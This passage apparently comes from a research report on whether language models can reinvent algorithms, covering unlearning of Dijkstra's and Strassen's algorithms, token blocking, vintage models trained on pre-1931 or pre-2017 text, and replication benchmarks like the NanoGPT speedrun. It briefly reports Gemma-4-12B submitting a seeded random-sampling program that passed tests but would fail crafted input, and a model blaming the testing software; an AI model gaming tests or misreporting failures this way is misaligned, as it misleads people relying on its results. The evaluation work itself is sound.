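At first this method can't teach the model anything, because a model that knows Dijkstra's algorithm typically reveals it in all 16 answers. Every reward is then 0, and no answer beats the average. Zhao and colleagues therefore begin with a "cold start", which is ordinary training on about 3,000 examples of a model saying it doesn't know the algorithm. They make these by replacing the algorithm's name in a question with a random string and giving the question to the original model, which replies that it doesn't know any such algorithm. Then they put the real name back. To keep the model from learning only to open with a refusal, they also supply the first words of an answer with each training question, "Okay, I remember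 it:", and the model has to continue from there.

The grader gives no credit to an answer that correctly describes the core mechanism of Dijkstra's algorithm, even if the answer omits the name or is "presented as a fresh derivation". An answer also counts as showing knowledge if it says that a priority queue, a structure that always returns the smallest item, can solve shortest-path problems. The training therefore penalizes the model for working out the algorithm as well as for remembering it, although the later test requires the model to work it out.

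Zhao and colleagues then measured forgetting with about 50 separate multiple-choice and open questions per algorithm, and had another model judge each answer five times. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the forgetting rate was only 72 to 82 percent, depending on the model. The April version had reported at least 98 percent for the same algorithm, so the figure depends heavily on how the training and the test are done.

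### The task, the time limit and the hints

The unlearned model next has to write a program for a problem that the target algorithm solves. The problem for each algorithm comes in eight versions. In one version of the shortest-path problem, the points are altars and the roads are ley lines. The model gets 128 trials at each of three hint levels. In each trial, it has up to 20 rounds to test code, submit a program and revise it if it fails.

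A time limit keeps slower methods from passing. Zhao and colleagues ran a reference program eight times on each test case, averaged the times, and set the limit 0.1 seconds above the average for the slowest case. They also read every program that passed. One task was to find the item that makes up more than half of a list, using one pass and almost no memory. Gemma-4-12B wrote a program that checked 64 positions picked by a random-number generator with a fixed seed. The program passed the tests, but they didn't count it because it would fail on a list built to defeat that seed.

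Even the prompt without hints contains information, because it states the running time that the solution has to achieve. Given the shortest-path problem, the intact Qwen3-4B-Thinking inferred from the required N² + M steps that the answer was probably Dijkstra's algorithm. The running time reveals more about Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply two n × n matrices. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, the ordinary method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. Repeating the cut inside every block gives about n^(log₂ 8) = n³ operations. Strassen's method needs only seven products, which gives n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. The prompt specifies n^(log₂ 7), so a model that can derive such exponents can infer that the solution uses seven products.

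The model still has to find the seven products. For example, one block of the answer is A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. Strassen's method obtains it by adding A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) and (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂, in which the A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel. Each of these two products also contributes to another block, and this reuse produces the saving. Nothing in the ordinary method suggests subtracting a block whose contribution will later cancel.

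The level-1 hint for Strassen's algorithm is to cut the matrices into quadrants and use fewer than eight multiplications, which gives little information beyond the exponent. The level-1 hint for Dijkstra's algorithm already describes picking the unvisited point that seems closest and updating its neighbors. The level-2 hints give the whole procedure step by step, including all seven of Strassen's products and the sums that combine them. Success at level 2 therefore shows that a model can turn a description into a working program, which is much easier than inventing the algorithm.

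After a failed submission, a verifier explains what went wrong without giving the solution. In the standard setting, the verifier is the same unlearned model in a second role.

### What the models recovered

Without hints, the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered its target in 30.1 percent of trials on average, Qwen3-4B-Instruct in 6.6 percent and Gemma-4-12B in 35.2 percent. For nine of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded in any of these trials. The algorithms they did recover tended to have a simple structure or a simple central idea. Step-by-step hints raised the averages sharply, and Strassen's algorithm was recovered only with those hints.

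The models did recover Dijkstra's algorithm without hints, and Zhao and colleagues reproduce parts of the transcripts. In one successful trial, Qwen3-4B-Thinking considered two algorithms that it still knew, found both too slow and gave up on the round. It then submitted a program that treated every road as having length 1, followed by Bellman–Ford, which ran out of time. In the fourth round it wrote that N² + M steps would be enough if it scanned all the open points for the nearest one instead of using a heap, and its program passed. The faster textbook version of Dijkstra's algorithm uses a heap, which is the usual way to build a priority queue. The model had apparently kept some memory of that version, and the running time in the prompt led it to the simpler one.

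In round 10 of a failed trial, the same model proposed using a priority queue to process points in order of their current distance, which is Dijkstra's algorithm. But it attributed the idea to Prim's algorithm, which solves a different problem, and went back to Bellman–Ford. By round 20, it suggested that the time requirement might be a mistake. Unlearning had penalized this link between priority queues and shortest paths, so the training may have taught the model to reject the right answer.

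Models succeeded much more often with feedback. In the April version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 11.7 percent of trials with no verifier, 22.7 percent when it verified its own answers and 49.2 percent when a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, verified them. Without feedback, its answers got shorter from round to round, and it sometimes blamed the testing software. But a model that starts in the wrong direction seldom changes course, and in the October version the number of algorithms that a model recovers at least once usually stops growing after two to five rounds. Additional trials, which start from scratch, may still add some.

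The table gives the models' recovery rates, in percent, before unlearning. These rates are a baseline for interpreting the failures.

| Target and intact model | No hint | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Dijkstra, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.3 | 89.8 | 88.3 |
| Dijkstra, Gemma-4-12B | 52.3 | 72.7 | 84.4 |
| Strassen, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 |
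| Strassen, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strassen, Gemma-4-12B | 60.9 | 69.5 | 62.5 |

Without hints, both Qwen models fail on Strassen's algorithm even before unlearning, so their failure afterward is not evidence about invention. Only Gemma's result on Strassen is informative, because its success rate fell from 60.9 percent to zero. Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never used Dijkstra's algorithm without a hint, but succeeded nine times in ten with one. The prompt tells the model to derive a new algorithm rather than adapt an existing one, which may lead a weak model away from the answer. On average, the intact models succeeded without hints in 80.7, 38.0 and 80.3 percent of trials, compared with 30.1, 6.6 and 35.2 percent after unlearning.

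### Stopping a model from writing the name

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues blocked models from writing the names of algorithms, without changing the models' weights. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every candidate for the next token a score. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes it impossible to write. The team collected the names that each model used while solving a problem and blocked the first token of each name. Misspellings got around the early blocks. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking could not write "Dijkstra", it wrote "Dijsktra", and a round of blocking later it wrote "DJikstra". The final list of blocked tokens for this model and problem has 42 entries and also covers rival algorithms.

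The two larger models in the experiment had 32 trials per algorithm instead of 128. AIME25, a set of problems from a mathematics competition, tests whether the blocking harms reasoning in general.

| Model | Recovery, intact (%) | Recovery, names blocked (%) | Relative drop | AIME25, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 57.9 | 28% | 81.3, 72.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 48.9 | 39% | 82.2, 67.4 |
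| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8 | 75.9 | 19% | 93.3, 93.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6 | 77.8 | 21% | 81.7, 81.5 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on memorized knowledge. The strongest evidence is from the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the way to cut a network in two that removes links with the smallest total weight. Recovery fell from 69.5 percent to zero for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 93.0 percent to zero for Gemma-4-12B. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote out the algorithm when the name was available, but when the name was blocked, its first program considered only cuts that separate a single point from the rest. The model seems to have needed the name to recall the procedure, and without it could neither recall the procedure nor work it out.

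That makes the failures informative about reasoning, as long as the blocking did not cause them. Some of the blocking surely hinders the models. The blocked tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm include the single letters V and E, the standard symbols for the points and edges of a network, and both smaller models got clearly worse at competition mathematics. But the larger models lost only 0.2 points on AIME25 and 3 to 5 points on a coding benchmark, while their recovery fell by 18 and 21 points. General damage probably doesn't explain most of the drop in recovery.

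The successes prove much less, because the knowledge was still in the weights. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still solved the shortest-path problem in 93 percent of trials with the names blocked. It described picking the closest point and updating its neighbors, and wrote essentially the same program as before. It may have derived the procedure, or it may have recalled it without its name. The same doubt applies to the larger models, which recovered Stoer–Wagner in 31 and 69 percent of trials. Larger models may be better at deriving algorithms, but they may also have more ways to recall them.

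### Leftover knowledge and collateral damage

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on what a model could invent. They reason that unlearning never removes everything, so a model that was truly ignorant would do worse. Other research supports the claim that unlearning is incomplete. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested unlearned models by sampling many answers to the same question. One model had supposedly forgotten a news story about a Polish bus route. Its most likely answer was nonsense, but at least one of 64 samples contained the new route number, 669. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, found that rewording a question can also bring out knowledge that remains. They used one set of questions to make a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn claims from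 computer science papers. Its accuracy fell from 94 to 58 percent on those questions, but only from 89 to 88 percent on a second set about the same claims.

If a model has not fully forgotten an algorithm, repeated trials make it more likely to recall it at least once. A model with a 1 percent chance of recalling an algorithm in each independent trial has a 72 percent chance of doing so at least once in 128. This would hardly change the average recovery rate, but the algorithm would count as recovered. For the 11 algorithms that some model recovered, a low rate is therefore weak evidence of invention. For the other nine, the large number of trials makes the failures more informative, since a model with no success in 128 attempts probably has a true success rate below about 2.3 percent.

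The April version contains one check for leftover knowledge. The team used distillation to retrain the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking to imitate its own outputs, which can disrupt knowledge that unlearning has only hidden. The model could still recover the same algorithms afterward. This is some reason to think the recoveries did not come merely from leftover knowledge, although the distillation settings were mild.

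The upper bound also holds only if unlearning does not harm the model's ability to invent, which is a weak point in the argument. The reward penalized correct derivations of the same algorithm that the model later had to derive. In the April version, unlearning also lowered average AIME25 scores, from 81.3 to 77.0 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 85.0 to 75.0 for a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model. Such scores may understate the harm. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites evidence that standard benchmarks miss some of the knowledge lost along with the target. Damage to neighboring ideas, such as other graph algorithms, would matter most here because a model would build on them. One way to measure this damage would be to test the model that forgot Dijkstra's algorithm on problems that need Prim's, which it should still know.

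So the recovery rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often a model could reinvent an algorithm it had never seen. Leftover knowledge raises the rate, damage lowers it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The three models are also small and far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, which lowers the rate further as a measure of what AI can do. The nine failures show that models of this size seldom derive a less obvious algorithm after this kind of training, but they are poor evidence about a stronger model that had never encountered the algorithm.

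### Why the transformer is harder to remove

Dijkstra's algorithm is a comparatively easy target for unlearning. It has one name, a core that fits in two sentences and few close relatives, and a few dozen questions cover most of the ways people ask about it. The transformer would be harder in each of these respects. Even with Dijkstra's algorithm, the models still showed knowledge of it in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the answers after unlearning.

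One reason the transformer would be hard to remove is that it is mentioned so often. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. After unlearning, the models answered questions about both groups about equally badly, but when completing sentences from the biographies, they still scored about 20 points higher on the frequent ones. The gap between answering and completing was wider in larger models. Paul and colleagues also found that claims from less deeply rooted papers were easier to remove. Few ideas in computer science are more deeply rooted than the transformer, which appears in the documentation of many programs and in the name GPT, whose last letter stands for it.

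Another reason is that so much other knowledge depends on it. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this for biology in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on Wikipedia and varied how separately each one stored biology from everything else. When they then removed the same amount of biology from each, the models with the most separate storage lost only about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one under two of three unlearning methods. With the third, the difference was small. Entanglement also affects what survives. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), a simple statistical model used entanglement to predict, before any unlearning, which facts would leak afterwards. Its best score on new cases was 0.834, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

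For the transformer, the entangled material includes text that nobody would think of as describing it. Suppose a tester deleted every explanation of self-attention but left in the common warning that computation grows with the square of a prompt's length. A good model could infer that the network compares every word with every other word, which is half of the design. Remarks about attention heads, key–value caches or position encodings reveal more. The tester would also have to delete material on later rivals of the transformer, since their papers begin by explaining the transformer itself. All of this would fall within Yang's forget-closure.

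Removing that much would damage skills the agent needs for the test. To build and train a translation network, it has to write modern neural network code, and most examples of such code in its training data come from after 2017. Current software libraries include ready-made transformer layers, so the agent would also have to use older libraries, which it has read less about. Results from Paul and colleagues suggest how large the damage could be. On medical claims, one unlearning method did carry over to questions it had not trained on, where accuracy fell from 56 to 15 percent. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 65 to 47.

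The tester also has to preserve what was known in 2016, including the attention in RNNSearch, which is the most important ingredient. This requires removing some meanings of a word while keeping others. "Attention", "encoder" and "decoder" were all used in translation before the transformer, but a model has learned them mostly from later text, where they usually refer to parts of a transformer. A grader would have to reward a model for explaining how a decoder attends to a source sentence and penalize it for adding that a sentence can attend to itself.

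The penalty on derivations would then do more harm than it did with Dijkstra's algorithm. If training penalizes the model for proposing that all positions exchange information directly, the model may learn to avoid that idea, and a failure to reinvent the transformer would only show that the training had worked. If the grader allows such proposals, the model retains the idea it was supposed to forget. Training from scratch on old text avoids this problem, because a model that never learned the idea doesn't need training to suppress it.

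## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

Most builders of vintage models work on history or finance. Historians want a model that answers in a period's own terms. Economists want to test trading rules on old news with a model whose training text doesn't reveal how share prices then moved. Few of these builders study invention, but their work shows roughly how hard it would be to build a model trained on a wide range of text up to 2016 and nothing about the transformer.

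### Collecting, scanning and dating the text

One of the largest vintage models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States.

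All of this text was on paper, and the software that converts scanned pages into characters makes many mistakes. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has "Emerald Cit4" instead of "Emerald City". Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software reached 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple rules for cleaning up the errors raised this to about 70 percent. Newer scanning systems, which are language models that can read images, make fewer mistakes but sometimes add modern facts to the old text.

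The next step is to remove text that was added to the documents later. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. It was trained in about 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. The team discarded badly scanned books and removed library stamps, catalog numbers, donors' notes and web addresses. For talkie, Levine and colleagues used a classifier to detect sequences of words typical of later text, and discarded every document that contained them.

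To measure the effect of the cutoff, Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", a model of the same design that used the same amount of computation on recent web text. The twin did better on standard tests, but its lead shrank by roughly half when the team removed questions that made no sense from the standpoint of 1930. The two models were similar at arithmetic and at understanding language. The team suspects that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap. If so, much of talkie's weakness comes from the condition of its text rather than the cutoff itself. That is encouraging for a model with a 2016 cutoff, because most text from the years just before 2016 was digital from the start.

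### Instruction training without modern examples

A model that has only done this first stage of training continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers normally fix this by training it further on instructions paired with good replies, but people and AI systems with modern knowledge wrote nearly all the available examples. Levine and colleagues made their own examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had talkie reply to varied new prompts and trained it toward the replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, preferred. Claude's average rating of its replies rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Training on Claude's preferences also affected talkie's style, and an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles afterward. In a last round, talkie trained on conversations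 it had held with a larger Claude model.

Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM. Every word in a training reply had to occur in a passage published by 1913 or on a short list of words like "the" and "this", and a program rejected any reply that broke the rule. Claude wrote questions to go with the first thousand replies, and people checked them. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for given replies, producing another 287,860 question-reply pairs. Modern models also helped select the material, but the rule kept them from adding modern words to the replies.

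The rule probably makes a model's replies worse. In head-to-head comparisons on 376 prompts, the better version of TypewriterLM beat GPT-1900, another vintage model, 46.5 percent of the time. GPT-1900 is less than half the size of TypewriterLM, but its builder trained it on replies that a modern model wrote freely.

### What vintage models have produced

Levine and colleagues tested vintage models of several sizes on writing Python programs, a task that no text of 1930 mentions. Each prompt showed the model a few working Python functions and then asked for a new one. A model's score was the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts. The vintage models did far worse than matching models trained on the web, which includes code, but they improved slowly and steadily with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best-known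 case, talkie was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

This is real generalization, since talkie's training text contained nothing about digital computers, apart from any leaks. But it is a very small step, because the examples in the prompt supplied the language and most of the program, and the model had to work out only that decoding reverses encoding. Levine and colleagues also suggest asking vintage models for inventions from after their cutoff, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they report no such test.

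Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something like this with a project called Machina Mirabilis, which targeted the physics of the early twentieth century. Its main model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text. *Nature* reported on this and similar attempts in 2026. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a summary of that report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Hla described the photoelectric effect to the model. In this effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the energy of each electron depends on the light's color, not its brightness. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets. Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Hla also gave it the thought experiment that led Einstein toward general relativity, in which a person in a closed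 elevator can't tell acceleration from gravity. In most attempts the model failed, producing sentences that sounded like the physics of its period but didn't connect the phenomena.

The answer about pulses is close to Einstein's idea, but it leaves out that each packet's energy is proportional to the light's frequency, which is how Einstein explained the role of color. Somebody who already knew the answer picked this phrase out of many outputs, and in 1900 nobody could have known that it was the promising one. The elevator is a very large hint, because Einstein thought of it only in 1907 and it contains the central insight of general relativity.

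Several details of Hla's training make even the near miss hard to interpret. The standard version "includes some post-1900 data", according to the page for a cleaned version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Hla also used reinforcement learning on experiments that contradict nineteenth-century physics, and for one version kept the checkpoint that scored best on a physics evaluation (*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*). Scoring explanations of the photoelectric effect requires knowing which are right, so both the reward and the choice of checkpoint can give the model some of the answer. Hla also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, and the later cutoff adds Max Planck's early work on radiation.

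### How later text gets in, and how builders find it

The simplest check for leaks is to measure how surprising descriptions of events from different years are to a model. A text's surprise is one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, two bits if one quarter, and so on. Dividing the surprise by the text's length in bytes (roughly, characters) makes long and short texts comparable. Levine and colleagues did this for nearly 5,000 one-line descriptions of historical events. With Talkie, surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

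Luo and colleagues repeated the measurement with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. For a description of 100 characters, the difference is about 47 bits, so the model assigns the later event a probability around a hundred trillion times lower. Some of the difference is due to new names and vocabulary. An average is also a poor test for single leaks, since a model could predict one later event perfectly and still predict the others badly.

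Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events directly. They described each event, asked what it was and when it happened, and had a modern model grade the replies. The table gives the share of replies that added something correct and specific to the description.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Events before cutoff (%) | Events after cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
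| talkie, first stage only | 1930 | 13 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| talkie, after instruction training | 1930 | 13 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, first stage only | 1913 | 7.24 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, after instruction training | 1913 | 7.24 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, after instruction training | 1900 | 3.29 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (London texts) | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The low rates in the last column need to be compared with the rates in the column before it. TypewriterLM could say something correct about only a fifth of the events from before its cutoff date. It would miss most leaked events too, so the amount of later knowledge in it is probably several times what the test found. Talkie's measured leaks tripled after instruction training, either because the training with Claude added later knowledge or because it made talkie better at expressing what was already there. Some of these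 replies may be lucky guesses, though. When Luo and colleagues also required the right year, no model got more than 0.1 percent of later events.

When asked when the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, TypewriterLM gave the year 1918, five years after its cutoff. This leak probably came from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that describes the new republic's territory. The library's main date for a volume in a series can be the year the series began, which in this case was 1882. A filter for text up to 1913 therefore let through volumes printed after the First World War. The same fault explains how an earlier version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the journal of the US House of Representatives has appeared since 1789. The source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, has not been found.

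Other leaks come from introductions and footnotes that editors later added to old books. Talkie's filter missed some of this material, so the 7-billion-parameter version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. Some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany also leaked into the larger version.

A leaked idea would be harder to find than a leaked event, because a tester can't ask a model about self-attention without describing it, and the description gives away the answer. Searching the training text for "transformer" wouldn't help much either, because in 2016 the word already meant an electrical device or a toy robot. The tester would have to search for later phrases such as "multi-head attention" and then measure whether the model assigns them a higher probability than it would if it had seen only earlier text.

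### Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows

A much cheaper substitute is to instruct a current model to answer as if its training data ended at some date. The forecasting experiment described earlier showed that this doesn't work well. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured where it fails and whether better instructions help. They tested GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B on three kinds of question: facts that changed after the date, words that changed their meaning, and "counterfactual" questions, where later knowledge bears on the answer only indirectly. For example, one could ask a model with a pretended cutoff in 2019 how busy airports will be in 2020. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, but a model trained on text about it may still use that information.

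With a plain instruction, the models answered 65 to 81 percent of the factual questions as the cutoff date required, but only 39 to 62 percent of the counterfactual ones. Asai and colleagues then had the models write one sentence before answering, either restating the cutoff ("self-recall") or giving relevant facts from before it, with their years ("question-recall"). Self-recall followed by question-recall gave the best results overall.

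| Counterfactual questions answered correctly (%) | Plain instruction | With "Let's think step by step" | Self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

So even the better prompts failed on roughly 30 to 40 percent of these questions. The middle column is more worrying for research tasks. Asai and colleagues suggest that when a model reasons at length, it recalls relevant facts from after the cutoff and relies on them. Inventing a network design takes a lot of reasoning, and later knowledge of the transformer would affect almost every step, from the choice of problem to the optimizer settings.

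Results look more favorable on their other test, which measures whether a model can withhold a fact when asked about it by name. Llama-3.3-70B must say whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events has ever occurred, while pretending that its knowledge ends zero to nine years before the event. Recall prompts raised the success rate from 72.0 to 89.5 percent, and here step-by-step reasoning also helped, raising it to 82.2 percent. But the correct answer is "No" at every cutoff, so a model that always answered "No" would get a perfect score. A model that denied having heard of the transformer could still use what it had learned from it to decide which experiment to run.

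### Models whose text ends between 2010 and 2017

Finance researchers have already trained models with almost the right cutoff, because they need a separate model for each year to test a trading rule fairly. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in date order. They released a copy of the model trained on text up to the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The December 2016 copy is the closest existing model to the one this question requires. Because the training text is in date order, the same method could produce a model that stops at the end of May 2017, just before the transformer appeared.

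*DatedGPT* (2026) is another series with yearly cutoffs, and each of its models was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced instruction-trained versions of the ChronoGPT models, whose cutoffs go back to 1999. The models in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) have cutoffs from 2010 to 2024, but they trained only on calls in which companies discuss their results, so they would be no help with questions about neural networks. The builders tested all these models mainly on finance and general language tasks. None of the builders reports asking a model with a cutoff before June 2017 for ideas about machine learning.

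The 2016 model of Kelly and colleagues would almost certainly fail to reinvent the transformer. Even the 2024 copy, trained on the full trillion tokens, scored only 35.1 percent on the harder half of a grade-school science test, where guessing would score about 25 percent because most questions have four choices. Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of about the same size without this kind of cutoff, scored 54.9 percent. If the tokens were spread evenly over the twelve years, the 2016 copy was trained on only a third of them. Its training text also came from web pages, while most machine-learning papers are PDF files, so it probably included few of them in full.

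The released copies would still allow a test that takes little compute. A researcher could write short descriptions of a hundred ways to change a 2016 translation system, including removing everything but attention, and measure how probable the December 2016 model rates each one. If the attention-only design ranked among the most probable, that would be some evidence that the literature already pointed toward it, though not that a model could have thought of it.

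### What a stronger 2016 model could read

FineWeb, the web collection that Kelly and colleagues used, has 15 trillion tokens of English from 2013 to mid-2025. If these were spread evenly over time, nearly 5 trillion would come from 2013 to 2016, though the true share may be quite different. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, and books and journals from 1931 to 2012 would add more, where copyright allows. About 6 trillion tokens therefore seems a reasonable guess for English text through 2016. Most leading companies don't publish how much text their models train on, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its 2025 Qwen3 models, a total that covers many languages and includes text written by other models.

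A sixth of the text is still a workable amount. Levine and colleagues think a trillion tokens would be enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT, and a 2016 collection would be several times larger than that and far cleaner. It would also be easier to date. A copy of a web page saved in 2016 can't contain a sentence written in 2018, whatever date the page gives. Public code repositories record when each change was made, so a tester can restore a program to its state on a given day.

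The shortage is worse in the subjects that matter most. If researchers had published 50,000 relevant papers by the end of 2016, at 10,000 tokens each, they would total half a billion tokens, less than a hundredth of a percent of the collection. A current model has learned about recurrent networks from those papers and from a decade of later courses, tutorials and discussions. Code is scarcer too. Google released its TensorFlow library in November 2015, and PyTorch, now the most common choice for research, came out in January 2017. A model with a 2016 cutoff would have seen about a year of TensorFlow programs and almost none written in PyTorch.

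A large laboratory could afford to train such a model. Kelly and colleagues needed about 28,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 4.2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take about 83 times as much, or 2.3 million GPU-hours if the hardware ran equally efficiently. At two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly 4.7 million dollars, excluding any later training.

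### How later training and tools would give the answer away

A 2016 model would most easily pick up the transformer during its later training. To teach their models to follow instructions, Kelly and colleagues took recent collections of examples and had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, remove everything that could go out of date. They instructed it to keep programming tasks and tutorials, whatever tools these mention. One of their examples of timeless text describes a feature of React 18, a 2022 version of a web-programming library. GPT-5 nano kept 94 percent of one set of coding examples and 99 percent of the other.

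The filter would pass a tutorial on building a translator from attention layers, because it is a programming tutorial. Letting such text through does little harm when the model is used to predict share prices, but it would ruin a test of whether a model can reinvent the transformer. Kelly and colleagues describe the filter as similar to the one used for ChronoGPT-Instruct, so a model's stated cutoff may not cover everything it learned after its first stage of training. Training on replies written by a current model is just as risky, because they can pass on habits of thought from after 2017, such as processing everything in parallel or expecting larger networks to do better, even if they contain no later terms.

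Clean alternatives exist, and they are easier to find for 2016 than for 1913. By 2016, programmers had been answering each other's questions on public websites for years, so a tester has millions of dated questions and replies to use. To train reasoning, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with problems that a program can check. A tester could use mathematics and programming contests from before 2017. The reward would depend only on whether the answer is correct or the code runs, so it would give the model no information about how to design a translator. Where training needs a judge of style, a tester could use an earlier copy of the same vintage model, as Levine and colleagues hope to do for talkie.

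The computer the model works on needs the same care. An agent could find transformer layers in current libraries, or the code of its own network, since all the vintage models described here are transformers. Library versions from 2016 don't run on current GPUs without changes, so the tester would probably have to remove the later parts from a modern version. A search tool is another risk, even if it covers only old papers. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* points out that the program that finds relevant documents is also a trained model and can carry later knowledge, and its authors know of no measurement of this leak. For the query "faster translation", a search program trained on today's text might rank the 2016 papers on attention without recurrence first, because later writers so often mention the two together.

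### What success and failure would show

If a carefully built model with a 2016 cutoff produced a working transformer, the result would be hard to dismiss. The main objection would be that later text had leaked into the training data, and investigators could search the data for such a leak, as Luo and colleagues did for Czecho-Slovakia.

Failure would be much harder to interpret. The largest vintage model described here has 13 billion parameters, and the models that now do research on their own have had far more training, much of it on long tasks with code and experiments. A model that can barely reverse a cipher has no realistic chance of designing, debugging and tuning a translation network, whether or not it could produce the idea for one. Its failure would therefore be poor evidence about what frontier models can do.

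A control task would help separate the two explanations. The tester could first ask the 2016 model to build something it has read about, such as a translator with RNNSearch's attention, and get it to work. If it can't, its failure on the transformer shows only that it lacks engineering skill. If it can, but never tries self-attention in many attempts, the failure is evidence about invention, at least at that level of ability. Training models of several sizes would also help, because a success rate that rises with size, as talkie's did in Python, would suggest what to expect from a larger model.

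## Agents that repeat recent research with the result withheld

Unlearning damages a model, and training only on old text leaves it weak, so a tester who wants to study the strongest models unmodified has to pick a discovery other than the transformer. Testers usually take a recent study, give an agent its research question or starting code, withhold the result, and score how much of it the agent finds. Graders can then compare the agent's answer with a published one, and if the study is recent enough, the model may not have read it. But several of the tests below use results older than the models, so they don't meet that condition.

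Some of these tests supply working code and a number to improve, such as training time, so the agent learns after every experiment whether it has made progress. Others supply a question, and the agent has to decide what to measure and when it has an answer.

### Reproducing a series of records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, until its loss on a collection of web text falls to 3.28. By May 2025 they had set 21 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Every record comes with its training script, so the records form a dated list of improvements, each with a known starting point and a measured gain.

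Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this list into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent receives the script of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The agent works either without a hint or with one or more of three kinds: pseudocode for the change, a description in ordinary prose, and a short imitation of a research paper about it. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

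share = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

Suppose one record is 12 minutes and the next is 10. An agent that cuts the 12-minute script to 11.5 minutes has saved half a minute of the two-minute improvement, so it recovers 25 percent. An agent that returns the old script unchanged scores zero, and one whose script finishes in under 10 minutes scores more than 100 percent.

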